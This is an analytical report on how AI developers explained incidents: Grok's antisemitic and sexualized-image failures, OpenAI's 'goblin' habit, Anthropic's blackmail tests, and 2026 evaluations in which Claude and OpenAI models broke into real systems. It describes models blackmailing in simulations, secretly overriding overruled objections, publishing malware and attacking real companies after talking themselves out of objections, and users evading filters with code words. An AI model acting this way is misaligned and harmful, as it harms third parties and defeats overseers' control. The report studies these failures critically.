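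xAI may have meant only that it had not altered the model that week. In that narrow sense the claim could well be true. But most readers would take it to mean that the model was sound, and the company had a commercial reason to want them to. It had launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts. Fortune (2025) reported the following week that xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish, and that it said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

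The word "deprecated" also complicates xAI's explanation, because Grok presumably once followed the retired instructions. If it did so on X without praising Hitler, the instructions weren't enough to cause the behavior, and something else must have changed since. That could have been the model behind the bot, if xAI had replaced it in the meantime, or the prompt update of the July 4 weekend. xAI didn't say when the old instructions were last in use.

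xAI blamed a retired line about offending the politically correct, which had come back by accident. Its explanation left out the weekend update, in which it had deliberately added a published line about politically incorrect claims. That omission is awkward because the two lines push in much the same direction. The timing partly supports xAI's account, since the new lines were live for a couple of days before July 8 and seem to have produced partisan answers rather than Nazi ones. But the old and new lines may have been worse together. xAI could have separated their effects by running the same threads through four versions of the prompt: one with both sets of lines, one with only the old lines, one with only the new lines, and one with neither.

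### The remark about the surname

The Steinberg reply is hard to explain as an echo of other posts. The user had asked only who was in the screenshot. The troll's post was hateful, but it was about white children, and Grok attacked its author instead of joining in. The surviving screenshots don't rule out that other posts in the thread contained the meme about Jewish surnames, but if none did, Grok supplied it. Engadget reports that some of the replies with Nazi references came without any prompting.

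Grok's instructions may explain why it was willing to be offensive, but an instruction to match a post's tone can't supply a stereotype that isn't in the post. Grok must have learned the stereotype in training, as any model trained on a large part of the internet probably does. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which can be full of misinformation.

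Musk's second explanation fits this better than xAI's does. On July 12, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing chatbot and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

Musk may have been talking about Grok's politics in general rather than the July 8 replies, and he was also advertising a future product. Still, he had tried to fix the problem where xAI said it was, reported that this didn't work, and blamed the part of the system that xAI had cleared the same day. The admission was awkward for him, which makes it stronger evidence. Before Grok 4's release, an expert quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*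 had similarly thought that a fix would probably require retraining the model, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids".

### How a narrow instruction can bring out a whole character

Research on emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, suggests how a line about political correctness could lead to praise for Hitler.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned politics or ethics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended harmful acts or said that AI should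 rule over humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, it gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

They also trained a copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy stayed almost entirely normal. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant, since someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program has a different character from someone who helps a teacher.

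OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

The idea is that a model learns many characters from its training text, and a few traits can be enough to make it reproduce the rest of a character. Three lines asked Grok to be an engaging person who enjoys offending the politically correct in a thread on X. The model has presumably seen many posters like that in its training text. Some of those posters also share memes about Jewish surnames. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so on this view the model added the antisemitism from what it had learned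 about such posters.

This is still an analogy, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions and these two experiments involved fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2025) tested a closer case in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, putting examples of narrow bad behavior in the prompt without changing the models' training. In the first version of the paper, 64 examples led three leading models to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 2% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the type of example. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58% in the worst case. Dozens of examples are a much stronger influence than three sentences, so these rates can't be applied to Grok. But they make it plausible that text in the prompt could change Grok's whole manner without any change to the model. The effect still depends on the characters the model has already learned, so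 it can't be independent of the model.

### Sixteen hours

The old instructions were live for 16 hours, about as long as Microsoft left Tay running in 2016. In May, xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI said its staff noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating immediately. The sixteen hours that began at 11 PM ended at 3 PM the next day. Even if "morning" meant just before noon in California, Grok kept posting for about three hours after xAI knew there was a problem, and if staff noticed at eight, it kept posting for seven. xAI didn't explain the delay. The team may not have existed yet, or it may have lacked the authority to switch off a prominent product the day before a launch. The overnight replies may also have been mild, with the worst coming late. A list of the deleted posts with their times would show whether that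 was the case.

The promised review of prompt changes also had a gap, because it covered employees' edits to the prompt, while the July change came from the code that assembles it. A reviewer who compared the old and new prompt files might have seen nothing wrong. A short test with ordinary questions would very likely have caught the May change but could have missed the July one, because a question about baseball gives the model no hateful thread whose tone it could match. A useful test would have run each software update on a few hateful threads and had someone read the replies.

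xAI wrote that it follows standard procedures before it releases changes to the bot, according to a copy of the thread on *groks instructies*, a Dutch website. Members of a congressional task force on antisemitism wanted to know more. Their letter, Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asked which checks xAI had introduced after May, whether it had followed a different process for the July update, and whether its evaluations before either release had shown any warning signs. An answer to the last question would help to establish whether xAI had missed a check or ignored one.

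### Grok's praise for Musk

In November 2025, according to the Guardian, Grok told users that its owner, Elon Musk, was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci. Musk responded on November 20 that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him.

Some users were trying to get silly answers, and many more joined in once the first screenshots spread. That explains why people asked Grok to compare Musk with athletes and geniuses, but not why Grok kept favoring Musk. Anyone with access to that version could have tested the effect of the prompts by asking the same questions a hundred times with another executive's name in place of Musk's. If Grok had praised the other executive just as much, the prompts would have been the main cause.

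xAI had also acknowledged a related weakness four months earlier. As Willison recorded in July, the company said that Grok 4, when someone asked "What do you think?", reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes a line that xAI then added to the system prompt, which said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Borrowing Musk's opinions is not the same as praising his physique, and xAI may have finished the fix by November. But the company knew that its model had treated Musk as a special authority, and Musk's explanation mentioned only the users.

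### Sexualized images of real people

The next failure did far more harm. Since about April 2025, X users had been able to tag Grok and have it edit pictures. In July, xAI gave it a better image model, Grok Imagine, which preserved the face in the original photo more accurately. On December 23 and 24, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including ones other people had posted. Within days, users were turning ordinary photos of women and children into sexualized images, many of which appeared publicly on X.

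This chronology and the fullest version of the companies' explanation come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law. X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards, using innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to get explicit images from Grok. They said they learned of this on December 28 and began investigating. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

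The users who asked for these images were plainly to blame for asking, but it is doubtful that most of them needed a trick to get them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said outright that those people had not consented. With Tay, Microsoft could at least say that outsiders had found a trick it hadn't thought of. The companies' list of code words suggests that users found a trick with Grok too, but if a filter let "floss" through because it looked only for explicit terms, it was a weak filter.

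The volume of images also makes it unlikely that a small group of determined rule-breakers was responsible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, more than 23,000 of them showing children. Another estimate was 1.8 million since December 29. The commissioner took no position on the exact number but noted that the companies hadn't denied such images existed.

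Figures from the nonprofit AI Forensics come close to testing how much restricting Grok's image feature helped. The group examined more than 20,000 images that Grok had made between December 25 and January 1, and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. By January 13 and 14, after the companies had begun restricting the feature, the share in its sample was close to 10%. Minimal clothing is a much broader category than illegal content, and some users may have stopped because of the publicity or the threats. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says the companies also limited some image features on X to paying users, so part of the drop may be due to fewer people using the tool rather than stricter limits on what it would make. But if the restrictions, including the paywall, caused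 most of the drop, the companies could have prevented many of these images by launching the feature with them in place.

The companies also made some deliberate choices about sexual content. On January 14, Musk wrote that Grok was "supposed" to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults when users enabled adult content. A developer that permits some nudity has to distinguish imaginary adults from real ones, and adults from children, in every request. This is harder than refusing all nudity, and the edit button created more chances for mistakes by letting users have Grok alter photos of real people.

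A privacy impact assessment might have raised this problem before the launch. According to Mondaq, a legal analysis site, xAI did not finish its assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after it released the tool, and the Canadian investigation found that the finished assessment still did not accurately reflect the risks.

### What regulators had found by December 2026

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings on June 11, 2026. X and xAI had argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that each user, not the company, collected and used the personal information in a photo. Dufresne rejected this because the companies gathered the photos, ran the tool and offered it as part of a business. He held them accountable for the images and found that they had broken the law by not obtaining valid consent.

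He acknowledged that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown these to be effective. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that he had recommended suspending the tool until it had adequate protections. The companies declined, and he has no power to force them. His decision settles who was responsible under Canadian privacy law. It is less informative about the engineering because he relied largely on the companies' written answers and public sources, and because xAI said it could not reliably count the harmful images made on its own app and website.

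Other authorities were slower. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and said in October that it was now deciding whether X had broken the law. If it finds a breach, it must first issue a provisional decision and let X respond. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

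EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk assessments, points out that X filed three of them before the scandal without assessing Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that xAI removed or never built the safeguards "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The staffing figure is consistent with her conclusion, but her article argues for stricter enforcement, and a small team is only indirect evidence of why the company released the button when it did.

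Virginia and Oregon filed lawsuits on November 23, 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the first by states against SpaceX over Grok's images. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had become the owner of X and xAI in February. The states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards and, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), profited from the feature. Popular AI reports that X responded the same day by again saying that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. X also said that it had strengthened its protections and works with law enforcement. No court has ruled yet.

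### Apologies that Grok wrote

Reporters and officials have repeatedly had trouble telling xAI's statements from Grok's, partly because xAI published its July postmortem from the chatbot's account. Maginative's article opens by saying that Grok had apologized, then notes at the end that the posts appear to be an official company statement. An equally ambiguous post from the evening of July 8 said that Grok was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and that xAI had taken action against hate speech. Czopek attributes the post to Grok, but it reads as if a company employee wrote it.

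The difference matters because a chatbot normally has no access to its developer's server logs or records of who approved an update. As in May, Grok could only guess at the cause or repeat what others had written. Grok's first explanation for the antisemitic posts, "an earlier model iteration", conflicts with xAI's account, in which the model was not a cause. After xAI published that account, Grok told users that it had been an "unwitting echo for extremist posts" because of deprecated code. Grok's statement does not confirm xAI's explanation, because Grok could have read that explanation first.

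Grok 4 gave an even clearer example that July. When people asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found coverage of the MechaHitler posts and sometimes answered with that name. Willison noted that xAI itself reported this. The model was repeating news stories about its predecessor, so a reader who took the answer as a confession would have reversed cause and effect.

Users can also prompt Grok to apologize or to refuse. On December 28, 2025, Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualized clothing. The Canadian commissioner's chronology lists the apology without identifying its author. Ars Technica found that Grok wrote it because a user had asked for a heartfelt apology. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologize, Grok wrote one that dismissed the people who had complained. Neither text shows what xAI knew about the image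 or whether anyone at the company was sorry.

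## Spring 2026: odd words and blackmail traced back to training

In July 2025, xAI said it had tested its explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts, but it published no numbers. In spring 2026, OpenAI published measurements along with its explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic did the same when it explained why Claude had chosen blackmail in simulated tests.

### Counting goblins

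In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases alarming. Even after a 175% rise, a word that was very rare before would still be rare.

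With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI found the mentions were concentrated in replies to people who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The parts of the prompt OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Dividing each share of goblins by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

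- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

On average, then, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This is only a correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the prompt would probably make any model more whimsical. But the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training.

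### A reward for creature words

OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, the company's coding agent, staff collected answers the model had written during training. For each task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with either word.

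This is better evidence than the usage figures, because comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in what people asked. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since an answer containing it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in finished answers and scoring them again. Either way, training with a reward that favors answers containing "goblin" will make the word more common.

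### How the habit got out of Nerdy

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. That is plausible, but both rates would also rise if something else in the training, such as a new batch of data, made goblins more common everywhere. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and count the goblins in ordinary answers, but it reported no such run.

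OpenAI also suggested that a feedback loop contributed. In this account, the reward led the model to use the word "goblin" more often during training, OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and those examples made the model still more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained the kind of examples a loop would need, but the search doesn't show how much they contributed.

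Two later events come closer to a counterfactual test. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This removed the prompt but didn't change the model that the reward had shaped. The drop is also less informative than it looks, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions and retiring it would remove most of them whatever the cause. The other event was the release of GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy, so the prompt was clearly not necessary by then. The feedback loop would explain this, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

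Outside researchers have since tested the transfer step. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one system prompt per training run, then counted how often goblins came up under other prompts. The habit spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but after training under the first line of the Nerdy prompt, it mostly stayed confined to that prompt. In general, a habit spread further if the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to that of its default assistant character.

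Earlier training changed this result. Averaged over three system prompts, models trained only under a specific prompt mentioned goblins in 64% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under the others. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt and then repeated the procedure, the rates rose to 73% and 68%. The first round alone had produced goblins in 46% of answers under the other prompts, so the second round raised the rate even under prompts it did not use.

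This suggests that the effect of a reward confined to Nerdy might have stayed in Nerdy if goblins had not also entered the ordinary fine-tuning data. That makes the loop more important to OpenAI's explanation than the reward alone. But these models were far smaller, and the researchers trained them on examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Nerdy.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late to fix GPT-5.5. Employees testing that model in Codex immediately noticed it mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

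Outsiders found this line before OpenAI explained it. It was in a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's code, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. Willison quoted it on April 28, and Wired reported on it the same day, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29. It mentioned the instruction and supplied a command for running Codex without it, but did not mention that people were already asking about it. The publicity may have determined when OpenAI published, but it can't account for OpenAI's investigation, because much of that work must have been done earlier.

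More importantly, OpenAI didn't explain why the habit survived several releases. It had counted mentions of goblins in November and could easily have repeated the count for every new model. It didn't say whether anyone did so before GPT-5.4, or who decided to release GPT-5.5 with a written instruction instead of retraining it. That decision is easy to defend because a stray mention of a goblin does almost no harm, but a worse habit could arise the same way and might be harder to search for.

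OpenAI's most detailed public account of a training fault concerns the goblins, which hurt nobody. It published far less evidence about the thumbs-up ratings that it thought had contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. This may be partly because software can count uses of a word, whereas somebody has to judge whether praise for a business plan is excessive. The goblins also carried much less legal risk.

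### Why Claude chose blackmail

Anthropic's explanation, published nine days after OpenAI's, dealt with much more serious behavior, although it had occurred only in tests. In the 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers gave models from several developers invented dilemmas at work. In the best-known one, the model learns from a company's email that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. The researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and knew of no such case in real use of Anthropic's models.

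Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), considered three possible reasons. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The paper concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test Claude acted on its own with tools such as email.

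On X, Anthropic put more weight on where the behavior came from than on the gap. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it wrote that the "original source" was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The press went further in the same direction. Ars Technica ran an article titled *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), and The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". The technical post has only one hedged sentence about this, that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. These are versions of one theory, but emphasizing the stories shifts blame from Anthropic, which left the gap, to the people who wrote them.

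The evidence for the gap is reasonably good. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The comparison is clean because only the name changed, and it suggests that safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves rather than how an AI should behave. Claude's good behavior was partly limited to the Claude character, unlike OpenAI's goblin references, which spread beyond the character in which OpenAI had rewarded them.

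Anthropic also ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly, then leveled off early. This is evidence against the idea that safety training caused the behavior, because the behavior was there at the start and the training didn't increase it. It is much weaker evidence about whether training for other skills caused it, because the run concentrated on safety data. So did the later reinforcement learning experiments that Kutasov and colleagues cite against both rival explanations. Training a model extensively on coding tasks, with and without the safety data, would have been a fairer test of whether training for other skills had a bad side effect.

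### Fixes that work whatever the cause

Most of Anthropic's evidence is about how to stop the behavior. The "constitution" in the table is Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and act. Each of the first three rows shows an average across three tests of Claude Sonnet 4, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail and comes from a separate experiment.

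| What Anthropic added to the training | Misalignment before | Misalignment after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI | 65% | 19% |

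The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues present the stories' success as support for the idea that Claude's behavior came from its expectations about AI characters. The result shows that training a model on stories about AI characters can change how it acts, but it doesn't show where the bad behavior came from. If the furniture shop's supplier trained its chatbot on thousands of polite conversations and the insults stopped, the supplier still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had learned the insults from the tone training or from the internet.

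The results in the table don't establish that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. The advice data worked about as well as the best of the imitation dilemmas with roughly a twenty-eighth of the text, yet its conversations are about users' problems and don't retell or correct any such story. Anthropic reported no experiment in which it removed the evil-AI text from pretraining, or added more of it to see whether blackmail increased.

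### Taking AI out of the pretraining text

That experiment is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one good and one bad option.

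| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios matching the invented documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI reduced the bad choices, which gives Anthropic's explanation some support. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the filtered model still chose badly in 22% to 31% of cases. The filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI, so the result can't be attributed to evil portrayals alone. With two options, guessing would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect random choice as much as a learned preference for bad behavior.

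The last row matters most for judging Anthropic's reasoning. Adding good examples worked far better than removing the supposed cause, even though all the bad examples were still in the text. A fix can evidently counteract a cause without removing it, and it could presumably counteract a different cause just as well.

After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the model whose earlier training included extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If that holds for larger models, removing the science fiction from their training data could make them behave worse.

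### What the safety training had missed

For Anthropic, the behavior's origin may matter less than the failure to remove it. Its chat training had been good enough while people mainly chatted with Claude, but more of the same would probably not have helped, because the rate leveled off so early. Kutasov and colleagues found a simple, partial remedy. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the practice chats, and the model improved somewhat faster on the tests even though it never needed the tools.

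Anthropic also openly acknowledged that the problem had appeared in an assessment it ran while training the Claude 4 models. Neither version of *Teaching Claude why* explains why the company released those models anyway. Its reasons may have been sound, since the dilemmas were artificial, but an account of what went wrong should include them.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of better behavior, because Anthropic had trained it on imitations of the test, as it had Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic warns that training on imitations of a test can hide a problem without solving it.

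Newer models that pass the blackmail test still overstep their authority in other simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models play a research agent whose managers had overruled its ethical objections to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 5, though both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did it secretly in 11. The researchers searched for situations that would produce failures and refined this one against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, so the counts don't predict how often any of these models would do this in real use.

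## July to December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI explain agents that attacked real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations, also during tests. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

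Each company had to decide how to divide the blame between the test and the model, and Anthropic changed its answer within six weeks.

### An open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. On July 30, it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

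- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its assigned target, came across a real company with the same name and got into a database of that company's data. It did this in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry that Python programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
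- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, went looking for others and broke into a company's application.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic said Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because Anthropic had told it there was no internet. Anthropic also expressed "cautious optimism" because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company.

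The report came a week after the search began, and Anthropic didn't blame Irregular. It admitted that nobody had verified that the exercises were sealed off and that nobody was watching the runs as they happened. But its own description of the runs already contained evidence against its diagnosis, because an open connection explains how the models could reach these companies but not why they kept attacking after seeing signs that the targets were real. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of that objection, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real, but continued attacking.

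On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, which further weakened the open connection as an explanation. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

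### Testing what Claude said it believed

Anthropic published its full assessment on September 9. The company now called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and it added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. Anthropic had missed this incident in its July search and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

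Anthropic also criticized the method it had used in July, when it made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its evidence was the reasoning Claude writes out before each action. That is better evidence than the apologies Grok wrote on request, but it is still a model's account of itself. Anthropic checked that account in three ways.

In the simplest test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, one at a time and without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the output as real after only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of a simulation after 72% of them and didn't address the question after the remaining 27%.

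The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers asked the fresh copies whether the output was real and nobody had asked the original. That could explain the 27%, but not the 72%, where Mythos 5 addressed the question and got it wrong. The model could recognize a real system, but something earlier in the run led it to conclude that this one wasn't real.

The researchers also applied the counterfactual test to a belief by rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript with the evidence edited. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less.

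They reran the exercise from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns whether they added evidence of a real internet, evidence of a fake one, or no evidence.

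This result is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis, because changing what the model said about its situation had so little effect on what it did. But the belief still mattered. When the researchers inserted a line stating explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Any remaining doubt about whether the internet was real seems to have been enough for it to continue.

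Anthropic's third method was interpretability, which examines the activity inside a model instead of its words. One tool translates that activity into short written descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 steps, and in 19% of those the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic gives this result little weight because the tool can make things up. It therefore remains unsettled whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that it was attacking real systems, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions.

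### Different models, different faults

The same kind of rerun gave a different result for Opus 4.7. Its reasoning had explicitly described the target as a real company, so extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, and it kept engaging with the company's site in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut that to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had treated the matching name and its ability to reach the site as permission, without checking. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

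The reruns also weakened Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July. When researchers restarted the research model at the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic points out that it might have stopped later, but the fact that it backed off in the original run now looks like luck. Anthropic had warned in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

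Some results indicated that the exercises had contributed more to the models' behavior than an open connection. They had also left the models with impossible tasks and, in at least one case, no working way to quit. The research model had lost its target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but its command to end the task failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

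In July, Anthropic had also thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed which systems were off limits. The reruns partly tested this. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule in the opening prompt could have become much less effective long before the end. But these reruns began when Mythos 5 was already pursuing its plan, and an early rule might have kept it from starting on that plan.

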